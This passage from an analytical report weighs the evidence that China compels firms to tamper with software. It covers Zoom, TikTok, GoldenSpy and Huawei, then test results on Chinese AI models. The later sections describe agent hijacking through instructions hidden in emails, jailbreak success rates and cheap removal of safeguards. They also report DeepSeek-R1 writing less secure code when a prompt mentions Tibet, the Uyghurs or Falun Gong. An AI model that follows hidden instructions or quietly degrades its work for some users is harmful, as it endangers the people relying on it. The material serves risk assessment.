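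Some American employees also cooperated before any shutdown. In December 2017, one replied that he totally agreed with Jin's list of "illegal" uses, which included religious groups and commemorations of the massacre. Saying that the state compelled every account closure would therefore exaggerate how much force it used.

The quarantine zone is the part of the case that most resembles tampering, because employees secretly made a product work worse for users in another country after a request from a Chinese regulator. But officials had asked Zoom to end the meetings, and the staff themselves chose to slow them down instead. The staff could also pick out one user and reverse the change at any time because Zoom ran the servers, whereas a developer has no such control over an open-weight model that customers have downloaded.

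Officials continued to contact Zoom about political meetings after Jin left, in March, May and June 2021. Investigators found no indication that the company acted on these requests. Zoom had by then stopped selling its services directly in China, so it presumably had less to lose by refusing. A developer such as Baita, whose staff and main market are in China, could not reduce its dependence on the country so easily.

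### ByteDance and TikTok

The American government has looked hard for evidence of Chinese pressure on TikTok. In July 2024, it defended a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Officials submitted sworn declarations, and redacted copies are in the case file from the U.S. Supreme Court (2024).

Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, wrote that the agencies had "no information" that China had coerced either company into covertly manipulating what Americans see on TikTok. In the same passage, Blackburn warned that China might coerce them into handing over American users' data, but did not say whether this had happened. Later, however, Blackburn described China's influence operations and data theft in the United States as "not reliant on ByteDance and TikTok to date". Long stretches of the declaration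 are blacked out, so readers can't determine from the public version what the agencies know about user data.

Blackburn made a stronger claim about other countries, stating under oath in the declaration that intelligence reporting shows ByteDance and TikTok's global business acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The examples are redacted, including the countries, dates and agencies. The allegation is weaker than those in the Zoom case because readers have no messages or names to check it against.

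TikTok's response makes the claim more believable. In December 2024, the D.C. Circuit noted that the company "never squarely denies" having manipulated content at China's direction, and called its silence striking. TikTok was fighting to keep its American business, and a truthful denial would have helped it, although a company may avoid a sweeping denial because it can't vouch for every employee in every country.

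The judges upheld the law mainly because they found it reasonable to expect that TikTok would try to comply if China asked. They accepted that the government lacked specific intelligence of Chinese coercion over American content, but thought this might reflect the limits of what it could monitor. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about data. It held, in a passage quoted by the Missoula Current, that the government could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get Americans' data, even if it had "not yet" done so. Both courts decided whether Congress could act on a risk, so their rulings are not proof that China has used TikTok against Americans.

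Public evidence indicates that officials can make ByteDance change its products in China. In April 2018, according to an FBI declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court file, the broadcasting regulator criticised two ByteDance apps for vulgar content and had them temporarily removed from Chinese app stores. ByteDance closed one of them, the joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder publicly apologised for failing to respect socialist values, and the company promised to hire 4,000 more people to monitor and censor content. ByteDance openly acknowledged all this. It was compelled censorship affecting users in China, because the regulator's power over app stores meant that refusing would have hurt ByteDance's business.

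### Evidence that shows access but no demand

ByteDance acknowledged that its employees had also used IP addresses to track the locations of journalists covering the company. Forbes reported this in 2022, although the FBI declaration dates the report to October 2020. A company trying to find a leaker has its own reason to track journalists, and nothing in the declaration connects the tracking to a government request. The episode therefore belongs with corporate misconduct rather than state demands, though it shows that employees could find a particular person's location.

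In 2024, former employees told reporters that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could open, and that TikTok's American business had several times approved sending data to China. If they were right, a Ministry of State Security officer could have asked ByteDance employees in China for the data, though this doesn't show that any officer did.

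Blackburn also cited a December 2023 study by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Because Instagram had more users, the researchers expected it to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts on a typical subject. It had about 11 times as many posts with hashtags about the Uyghurs and about 37 times as many with hashtags about Tibet. TikTok then removed the search feature that the researchers had used.

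Censorship could produce gaps like these, but so could Instagram's age, since it is several years older and has had longer to accumulate posts, or the 2020 TikTok ban in India, where many Tibetan exiles live. Removing the search feature made it harder to determine the cause. Even if TikTok did suppress the posts, the counts wouldn't show whether an official had asked it to, so any state demand remains inferred.

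Plaintiffs in a US civil suit make a broader accusation against Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. According to the *Opposition to Petition to Compel Arbitration*, a filing on Docket Alarm, they allege that Tencent routinely hands large amounts of private user data to the Chinese Party-state. The filing addresses whether the dispute should go to arbitration, as Tencent wants, not whether the allegation is true. The allegation is plausible for users in China, where several laws require companies to provide data, but on this evidence it counts only as inferred.

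### What transparency reports leave out

Many technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, publish transparency reports that count the requests they receive from each government. These counts include ordinary requests that never reach a courtroom, which a handful of scandals would miss, but the Zoom case shows several ways they can mislead.

A company's count of government requests may omit those that bypass the team recording them. From October 2018, Zoom's written policy required governments to submit formal legal documents, which a dedicated team would handle. Hugdahl found that this team had no role in requests from China. In September 2019, Jin told colleagues that the MSS and the cyber police preferred to contact his group directly, by telephone and in meetings. A report based on the dedicated team's files could therefore have shown no Chinese requests in a year when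 Zoom was working with the MSS to block accounts.

Even a complete log of requests doesn't show how many people they affect, because a request about thousands of users counts the same as a request about one. On 1 June 2020 Jin told colleagues that the police wanted data on users in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, by the next morning. A colleague sent him a spreadsheet of about 23,000 account and user IDs. If Zoom had logged this, it would have been one request. Zoom says the data was anonymised and that it has no reason to believe anyone passed it to the government.

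Censorship is even harder to count, because a company may act before anyone asks. In May 2020 Jin told a police officer about an upcoming meeting on Hong Kong and Tiananmen, which his team had found on its own. The officer told him to report anything similar immediately. After a general instruction like this, a company can close any number of accounts without receiving another request.

A transparency report also covers only the company that issues it. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, runs a separate app in China, Douyin, and the police would normally ask Douyin's operator for a Chinese user's records. TikTok could therefore truthfully report few requests from China even if ByteDance received thousands.

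Zoom later tightened its procedures, and its American legal department must now approve every government request. Zoom's *Transparency Report* states that its figures include the Chinese requests made around the Tiananmen meetings. Including them was more candid than leaving them out, but the company was under criminal investigation when it published the report. Other companies' logs have not had the same scrutiny, and some demands must be kept secret. A low count of Chinese requests is therefore weak evidence that officials made few demands, and a company may report more requests than others only because it keeps better records.

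### The cases compared

The table grades the main demands. "Users abroad" means that the demand or the company's response affected people outside mainland China.

| Case and date | Agency | Demand | Law named | Response | Users abroad | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, Wang Xiaoning, 2002–03 | Probably state security | Account details | Not reported | Supplied | No | Proved |
| Yahoo, Jiang Lijun, by November 2003 | Not reported | Draft email | Not reported | Supplied | No | Proved |
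| Yahoo, Li Zhi, by February 2004 | Not reported | User data | Not reported | Supplied, according to his lawyer | No | Inferred |
| Yahoo, Shi Tao, 2004 | State security | Customer details behind an internet address | Unspecified local rules | Supplied | No | Proved and admitted |
| ByteDance, April 2018 | Broadcasting regulator | Clean up two apps | Not reported | Closed one app and promised more censors | No | Admitted |
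| Zoom, New York critic, 2018 | Cyberspace Administration | End meetings and identify accounts | None | Slowed the meetings, then closed accounts | Yes | Alleged under oath |
| Zoom, shutdown, 2019 | Police and other agencies | Name a police contact and move data to China | Unspecified Chinese law | Submitted a plan | No | Admitted |
| Zoom, Tiananmen meetings, 2019–20 | MSS, police and Cyberspace Administration | End meetings and supply user data | None | Closed meetings and shared some data | Yes | Closures admitted; officials' role alleged under oath |
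| Zoom, one-minute rule and secrecy agreement, 2020 | Police and MSS | Faster takedowns and silence about MSS requests | None | Not established | Yes | Alleged under oath |
| Zoom, political meetings, 2021 | MSS, police and Cyberspace Administration | End or block meetings | None | No sign of compliance | Yes | Alleged under oath |
| TikTok and ByteDance, date redacted | Redacted | Censor content outside China | None in the public text | Complied | Yes | Alleged under oath |
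| Tencent, undated | Not specified | WeChat user data | Not reported | Handed over routinely | Unclear | Inferred |

The best-documented demands are for data that identifies political suspects in China and for the removal of political or otherwise unwelcome content. Three of the four Yahoo disclosures appear in court verdicts, and Zoom and ByteDance have both acknowledged changing what they did to satisfy officials. None of the twelve rows records an agency asking for a hidden change to a product that would harm customers in general. Most of these demands were about politics, but they came to light largely because dissidents and prosecutors pursued them, so the table can't show what share of all demands concern politics.

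Five rows of the table describe cases affecting users abroad, but they involve only two companies. Four concern Zoom, which has admitted closing meetings hosted outside China. The fifth is an allegation about TikTok that relies on intelligence the public can't see. Zoom is an American company, but it was exposed to Chinese pressure because it had staff and customers in China, as many Western software companies do.

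No demand in the table cites the National Intelligence Law. The Yahoo disclosures predate it by more than twelve years. Hugdahl's 82-page affidavit covers demands made from 2018 to 2021, when the law was in force, but names no Chinese statute as their basis. Blackburn cited the National Security Law of 2015 as a reason to expect ByteDance to comply, not as the basis for a particular demand. Officials may rely on the National Intelligence Law without mentioning it. Jin told Zoom's lawyers there was no legal paperwork for the requests to end the June 2020 meetings. He also wrote that the officials he dealt with would let him check their identification but wouldn't leave a copy.

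## Recorded cases of altered software and equipment, and who altered them

Investigators have reported hidden changes to tax software, software updates and telecoms equipment. These cases resemble model tampering more closely than the demands on Yahoo, Zoom and ByteDance do. The conclusions each case supports about Chinese AI developers depend on who altered the product, whom the change served and whether the maker knew.

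### The tax software

In April 2020 a technology company with government customers in the United States, Australia and Britain hired the security firm Trustwave to search its network for intruders. The company had recently opened offices in China, where its bank required it to install a program called Intelligent Tax. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* reports that the program paid taxes as advertised but also installed a second, hidden program, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy let an unknown outsider run any software on the company's machine with full control.

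Aisino, which belongs to a state-owned aerospace group, made the tax program Intelligent Tax. GoldenSpy was installed two hours after the tax program, without notice, and stayed on the machine if the user uninstalled the tax program. It communicated with servers unconnected to the tax program's. Another Chinese company, Chenkuo Network Technology, had digitally signed GoldenSpy and labelled it an upgrade service, although the tax program already had a working updater. Trustwave found versions from as early as December 2016, two months after Chenkuo announced a partnership with Aisino, but did not know whether anyone had used them before 2020.

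Trustwave published its findings on 25 June 2020. Three days later, according to *GoldenSpy* (2020), the tax software began silently downloading a program that deleted GoldenSpy, its records and finally itself. A second version followed within hours, disguised in a way that may have helped it evade antivirus programs. *GoldenSpy Chapter 5* counts five variants of the remover and 24 files in all. It also names a software company, Ningbo Digital Technology, whose website offered both the remover and a program that installed GoldenSpy.

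The removal shows that whoever removed GoldenSpy could send files through the tax software's update system. They might have worked for Aisino or one of its partners, or have broken into Aisino's systems. Dark Reading, a security news site, took the removal as confirmation that Aisino knew about GoldenSpy, though not that it was culpable. But Aisino could have learned of the program from Trustwave, which briefed the company before publishing.

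The American government came closer to blaming the Chinese state. The FBI's *Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software Contains Malware, Enabling Backdoor Access* (2020) warned of "potential targeting activity by the Chinese government". According to the alert, China had authorised only two companies, Aisino and Baiwang, to provide its value-added tax software. A state-owned engineering centre oversaw both, and the FBI linked that centre's origins to the Chinese military's signals intelligence department. The alert also reported that an American pharmaceutical company found a backdoor in Baiwang's software in April 2019.

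The Baiwang discovery may not be a separate case. According to SC Magazine's *2nd Chinese tax software program found to dish out backdoor malware*, Trustwave found a hidden program it called GoldenHelper in the Baiwang edition of the software, and also found that an Aisino subsidiary had developed that edition. If that is right, both hidden programs came through one corporate group, and counting them as two independent cases would overstate how common such tampering is.

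The published evidence shows that the state had the opportunity to direct GoldenSpy but little else, so state direction remains unproved. The state chose and supervised the software's suppliers, which would have made the product very well suited to an agency that wanted a foothold in foreign companies. But no published order, payment or message connects an agency to GoldenSpy, and Trustwave wrote that it did not know who was behind the program or why. In a second alert, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures Associated with Malware within Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software* (2020), the FBI interpreted the repeated silent removals as an effort to hide capabilities, though a company embarrassed by international press coverage might have done much the same.

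Trustwave allowed that GoldenSpy could have been just a badly designed updater, according to *58. Worse for Malware*, a podcast from the security company DomainTools. Bad design could explain why the program was difficult to remove, but it is a poor explanation for the two-hour delay and the separate servers, so someone probably meant to hide the program. The motive could still have been commercial, since Chenkuo and Aisino had described their partnership as "big data cooperation".

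Customers had to install the software to do business in China, but nobody has shown that the state forced Aisino to include the hidden program. Because the state already controlled Aisino's parent group, it might not have needed to. Most AI developers are private companies, so the case is a weaker guide to them than to a state-owned supplier.

### Break-ins at software makers

In three other cases the makers were victims. In July 2017 a financial institution noticed odd requests coming from a computer that handled its transactions, and asked the Russian security company Kaspersky for help. Kaspersky's *ShadowPad* (2017) traces the requests to server management software from NetSarang, which hundreds of large businesses used. A recent update contained a hidden module that sent basic details of each machine to the attackers, who could then switch on a full backdoor on machines that interested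 them. NetSarang said it had "unknowingly shipped" the module and quickly released a clean version.

Attackers also altered CCleaner, a program made by the British company Piriform for cleaning up computers. The Czech company Avast bought Piriform in July 2017. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that intruders had reached Piriform's build server, the machine that assembles the finished program, before the sale. Customers downloaded the altered version 2.27 million times, but the attackers sent a second piece of malware to just 40 computers, all at technology and telecoms companies.

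Avast also found a spying tool on four of Piriform's own computers, where it had recorded what staff typed, including in the program they used to write code. The attackers had apparently built that version for Piriform. The evidence of a break-in is therefore much stronger than in the tax software case, where investigators had evidence only from customers.

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, was the next known victim. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that between June and November 2018 attackers altered the program that updates ASUS computers, and estimates that more than a million people may have received the altered version. The attackers signed it with stolen certificates, so it looked genuine. According to Schick (2019), its backdoor checked each machine against a built-in list of several hundred intended targets.

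The evidence linking these attacks to China varies in strength. Kaspersky saw similarities between the NetSarang module and the tools of Winnti, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, but did not think they were enough to establish a connection. Avast thought a Chinese group called Axiom was probably behind the CCleaner attack, and SC Magazine's *Avast CCleaner hackers planned to infect victims with third stage Chinese hacking* reports that Cisco's researchers also linked the attack to that group, using other names for it. Schick identifies the ASUS attackers as Barium, which many researchers place in the same cluster as Winnti.

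Chinese hacking groups do not necessarily work for the state. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several alleged members of this group, one of whom had reportedly boasted of protection from the MSS. The group had also stolen virtual money from video-game companies, so some of its work was plainly for profit. But the CCleaner attack is easier to explain as espionage, because the attackers passed over millions of ordinary users, whose passwords a thief could have sold, to reach 40 machines at technology and telecoms companies.

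If the hackers were working for the Chinese state, these are cases of state tampering, because someone secretly altered a product to serve the state and harm the people who used it. They are not cases of compulsion, because none of the three makers was a mainland Chinese company and there is no sign that an official asked any of them for anything. They therefore belong in an estimate of how often a state tampers with software, but not in an estimate of how often Chinese companies obey orders to do so.

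An intruder could do the same to a model from Baita, the invented developer, by replacing its weights shortly before release, but would find it harder to pick victims. The intruders in the NetSarang and CCleaner cases learned which machines they had reached because the infected software contacted them. A model on the Ohio hospital's isolated computers could not contact the intruder, who would have to decide in advance which words or circumstances should trigger the hidden behaviour. Investigators found NetSarang's infected update and GoldenSpy by noticing unexpected network traffic, and the hospital's isolation would remove that clue too.

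### The Australian telecoms breach

The most serious public allegation about a Chinese company's product abroad concerns Huawei. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence officials had detected a breach of the country's telecoms systems in 2012, which began when a major operator installed a software update from Huawei. The update looked legitimate but contained code that copied all the communications passing through the equipment and sent them to China. After a few days the code deleted itself.

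Australian agencies concluded that Chinese spy services had infiltrated the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment and sent out the update. Six former officials also told Bloomberg that American agencies had confirmed a similar attack on Huawei equipment in the United States that year, but gave no details. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew.

Nearly two dozen former officials confirmed that they had received briefings about the breach, and seven described the evidence in detail. Their accounts are good evidence that the briefings took place but weaker evidence of the breach, because the officials were repeating what Australian and American agencies had told them and had not examined the equipment themselves. The investigators arrived too late to recover more than fragments of the code, and they reconstructed the rest from informants and intercepted conversations,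 which outsiders can't check.

A few people spoke on the record. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, confirmed the intrusion and the tampered update, which she had learned of after leaving government. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee at the time, declined to discuss particular incidents but confirmed that governments had privately shared evidence of tampered Huawei updates. Yet the committee's public report of October 2012 found only the potential for a breach, as Colin Hawes, a legal scholar in Sydney who has studied Huawei's ownership, notes. The committee may have kept evidence of tampering classified, or it may not yet have had any.

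The companies denied the story. Two former officials and executives had named the operator as Optus, which said it had no knowledge of any such incident. TPG, whose predecessor was Huawei's other big Australian customer, said it had never heard of one in any Australian network. Neither denial is conclusive, since intelligence agencies might not have told an operator everything they knew, and an operator would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. But both denials are specific and come from the companies best placed to have noticed an incident.

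In its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, Huawei said that its protections would stop anyone from installing an update that had been tampered with, that operators control what goes onto their networks, and that its service engineers cannot read or compile source code. Huawei was describing its safeguards as they stood in 2021. If they were also in place in 2012, a corrupt technician could not have carried out the attack alone, and the spies would have needed help from Huawei's development teams or a way round the protections. Huawei's own security chief, however, told Bloomberg that compromised workers were a "valid threat".

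By the grading used for the Yahoo and Zoom cases, the Australian claim is inferred, because it rests on unsworn statements. It is more credible than most inferred claims because of the number and seniority of the people behind it. If it is accurate, someone altered a Chinese company's product abroad for the Chinese state, probably without the knowledge of the company's leaders. It is unclear whether the technicians were compelled, since they might have been undercover officers, paid recruits or employees too frightened to refuse.

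Bloomberg made an allegation in 2018 that came closer to compulsion. It reported that Chinese operatives had secretly added tiny chips to server boards made for Super Micro, an American company, by bribing managers at Chinese subcontractors or threatening them with inspections that could close their factories. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro firmly denied the report, the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The claim is therefore much weaker than the Australian one, which a former senior official has at least confirmed on the record.

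### What British inspectors found

From 2010 Britain had an unusually close view of Huawei's products through a centre in Banbury that examined equipment for the country's telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but it employed staff with British security clearances. In 2019 it completed evaluations of 42 products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that the centre found "serious and systematic defects", including default passwords, outdated components and flaws in equipment that the public could reach. Some were so severe that British operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action.

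Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It attributed them to poor engineering, which left weaknesses that many kinds of attacker could exploit. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited that year's flaws in Britain. Huawei then fixed every flaw the inspectors had reported, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) still found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

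This is the best public evidence that a state did not tamper with a Chinese company's products, because expert inspectors with access to the source code had strong reasons to look. But in carelessly written code, a deliberate flaw would be hard to tell from accidental ones. By early 2020, the inspectors had confirmed for only eight product builds that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Inspecting a finished product could also miss an attack like the one Bloomberg described, in which the malicious code arrived in an update and disappeared within days.

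City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the UK government had not published the watchdog's annual report since 2021.

Open-weight models have had no comparable inspection. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way the Banbury staff could read Huawei's source code. A hospital might take some comfort from the British findings about Huawei's intentions, but it could not get the same check on Baita's model.

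According to Bloomberg, a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents in at least two cases. Huawei denied it. Even if the report is correct, the technicians were helping local customers, so it is not evidence that China ordered the work or that anyone altered equipment before selling it.

### Pinduoduo

A company can also alter its own software to exploit its users for its own benefit. In March 2023 Google suspended the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo from its app store after finding malware in versions distributed elsewhere. Researchers at Kaspersky and other security companies found that some versions exploited flaws in Android phones to gain access that users had not granted. CNN reported, citing current and former employees, that Pinduoduo set up a team of about 100 people in 2020 to look for such flaws,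 and that the company used the flaws to monitor users and competitors to increase sales.

Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious. CNN found no evidence that the company had given data to the Chinese government, so this counts as suspected commercial misconduct. The affected users were mainly in China.

The case still weakens the argument that engineers would refuse to build a harmful hidden feature or would quickly expose it. If the employees' account is right, a large team at a well-known company worked on such a feature for more than two years before outsiders noticed. An agency that wanted something similar from Baita might meet less internal resistance than that argument assumes. But Pinduoduo's staff could expect the feature to earn the company money, whereas a backdoor for the MSS would bring Baita mostly risk.

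### Hackers for hire

In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, chat logs and brochures for hacking tools, and showed that Chinese police and state security departments were among the company's customers. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, alleging that the company billed the agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

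Prosecutors also alleged that i-Soon carried out some intrusions on its own initiative and then tried to sell the results to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police. If so, those intrusions were not compelled. In November 2025, files attributed to KnownSec, a larger Chinese security company, appeared online. According to press accounts, they described hacking tools and lists of foreign targets. This suggests that i-Soon was not an isolated case, although there is less evidence that the KnownSec files are genuine.

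This market makes it less likely that an agency would need to compel an AI developer. If the MSS wants the Ohio hospital's correspondence, it can pay a contractor the price of a car, which is far easier and less risky than forcing Baita to tamper with its model. Early reports of software flaws may give the agencies another way into foreign networks.

But a contractor's intrusion reaches one organisation at a time, while a popular model may run inside thousands, including on machines with no outside connection. An agency that wanted that reach might think the extra trouble worthwhile. It could also hire a contractor to break into Baita and change the weights, or pay one of Baita's engineers to do it. The leaks are therefore a reason to lower an estimate of compelled tampering, and to lower an estimate of state tampering by any means, but by less.

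The files are also unrepresentative because they come from hacking contractors. They would show agencies buying hacking services regardless of what those agencies were asking of software makers at the time. Nobody has published a comparable collection of files on a large Chinese software company's dealings with the MSS.

### The count

The table includes the main allegations as well as the better-established cases.

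| Case | Who altered the product | For whom | Did the maker know? | Did the state compel the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax software in China, found 2019–20 | Unknown; Chenkuo signed GoldenSpy | Unknown; FBI suspects the state | Not established | Not shown |
| NetSarang, 2017 | Hackers, possibly Chinese | Unknown | No, according to the company | No sign of it |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Hackers, probably Chinese | Probably an espionage customer | No | No sign of it |
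| ASUS updates, 2018 | Hackers linked to China | Possibly the state | No sign that it did | No sign of it |
| Huawei equipment in Australia, 2012 (alleged) | Infiltrated technicians | Chinese spy services | No evidence that leaders knew | Not shown |
| Super Micro boards, reported 2018 (alleged and denied) | Chinese subcontractors | Chinese operatives | Denied | Alleged threats to subcontractors; unproved |
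| Huawei equipment in Britain, 2019–20 | Nobody; the flaws came from poor engineering | Nobody | Yes, once inspectors reported them | No |
| Pinduoduo, 2023 | The company, according to researchers and staff | The company | Yes, according to staff; the company denies it | No sign of it |

There is no publicly proved case of the Chinese state forcing a Chinese firm to sabotage a product sold abroad. The tax software is the nearest case with physical evidence, but its victims used it inside China, and nobody has shown who ordered the hidden program. The Australian case did involve a Chinese product abroad, but even if Australia publicly confirmed Bloomberg's account, the case would qualify only if the evidence also showed that China's spy services had forced Huawei to take part.

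## What is known about state control of Chinese AI models

Tax software and telecoms equipment are imperfect guides to AI models. Chinese regulators already openly control what AI models may say, through the Cyberspace Administration's 2023 regulation on generative AI. Testers have since measured the regulation's effects in publicly downloadable models and examined those models for security weaknesses.

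### How content rules reach the weights

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) quotes Article 4 of the regulation, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". They may not produce content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

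Article 17 requires a company whose service could sway public opinion, which in practice means any popular chatbot, to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national one, set out how companies should test their own models. They needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. They needed another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a developer couldn't pass by making its model avoid every question about China.

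Baita could meet these requirements by removing forbidden material from its training text, or by training the finished model further on approved answers and refusals. It could instead use a separate filter to block bad answers in its chat app. When Baita published the weights, the filter would stay on its servers, but the effects of the training would remain in the weights. Article 14 encourages developers to use training, because a provider that discovers illegal output must correct it by measures such as retraining the model.

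The regulation covers services for the public in mainland China, so it apparently would not apply to a model that Baita released only to foreigners. But Baita serves both markets and would have to pay for a second version without the censorship for foreign users. Webster observes that Chinese models have some political discipline "built into the weights themselves at release".

### Censorship in downloaded models

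CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025 and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Because the American models also agreed with some of these claims, some of the agreement must have causes other than Chinese content rules, such as ordinary error or state media in the training text.

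Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. CAISI reports that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with an average of about 26 percent of Party talking points, similar to the figure for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The average was 7 percent in English, and CAISI found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. These results can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek figures because the questions had changed.

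The difference between languages suggests that Moonshot was mainly trying to satisfy regulators at home. If the state had wanted to use Kimi to persuade foreigners, its answers in their languages would probably contain more Party talking points. Chinese training text also contains more state media, which could raise the Chinese score without any instruction from officials.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, has the clearest evidence that censorship can come from a model's weights. Its researchers ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before refusing, it would write a detailed plan, often with snippets of code, and then reply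 only that it could not assist.

Recent measurements of censorship are harder to find. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results only for capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but has no section on censorship. The rates above describe models from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less censored.

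These results show that the Chinese state can change how a model behaves for everyone who downloads it by regulating the developer at home. They are poor evidence of concealed sabotage, as is Baita's silence about 1989, because every developer with a public chatbot in China has to censor it. An agency that wanted a backdoor would have to give its instruction privately and ensure that ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor.

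Training a model to refuse takes skills that a saboteur would also need. Engineers at any capable AI company, including American ones, have these skills, so having them doesn't make Chinese developers more suspect.

### How easily attackers can misuse the models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also tested agent hijacking, in which an outside attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model reads while doing a task. Agents built on R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

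R1-0528 was also vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which users word a request to get around a model's refusals. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

A hospital that uses a model to read its incoming mail should take the hijacking result seriously. An intelligence agency might welcome such a weakness because it looks accidental, but criminals and rival states could exploit it too, including against DeepSeek's many Chinese users. Neglect is a simpler explanation than deliberate tampering, since making a model resistant to such attacks takes time and computing power that a company trying to catch up may prefer to use to improve capability.

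CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, fit that explanation. The testers checked whether the model would resist four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of these hijacked the model. They then used an automated system to devise new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American models.

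If the state ordered the whole industry to keep its exported models easy to hijack, Z.ai apparently did not comply. One company's result doesn't rule out that DeepSeek deliberately weakened its models. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI tested the closed models with their makers' additional protections switched on. A downloaded model lacks those protections, so they may account for part of the remaining gap.

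The political setting of CAISI's work is a reason to read its measurements more closely than its publicity. The 2025 announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also reported that a Chinese model had resisted every public attack, which makes its less favorable findings about Chinese models easier to trust.

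Other tests measure how much a model can help an attacker who uses it. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 could therefore help its users attack others, but these results are not evidence that it would harm the people who run it.

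The House committees' report on Chinese models discusses both kinds of danger under one finding. According to Bot Mutiny's news article *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that Z.ai's newest open-weight model refused about 95 percent of certain requests until someone weakened its safeguards, which cut the rate to between 3 and 6 percent at an estimated cost of $4,400. If changing a published model's behaviour is this cheap, a third party could do it and upload the altered copy under a new name, without help from the developer or the Chinese state.

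### Less secure code for sensitive groups

The result that most resembles tampering comes from CrowdStrike, which found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, even though they were irrelevant to the task.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination to each model five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

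R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt did not describe the customer, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each description produced only 250 answers, and with so many descriptions, a few gaps of that size would probably appear by chance. The pattern across descriptions is more persuasive. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code. These are among the Party's best-known sensitivities, and they would be unlikely to stand out together by chance.

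In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group, with accounts for its members. The application worked, but it did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws, with 35 percent storing passwords insecurely. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

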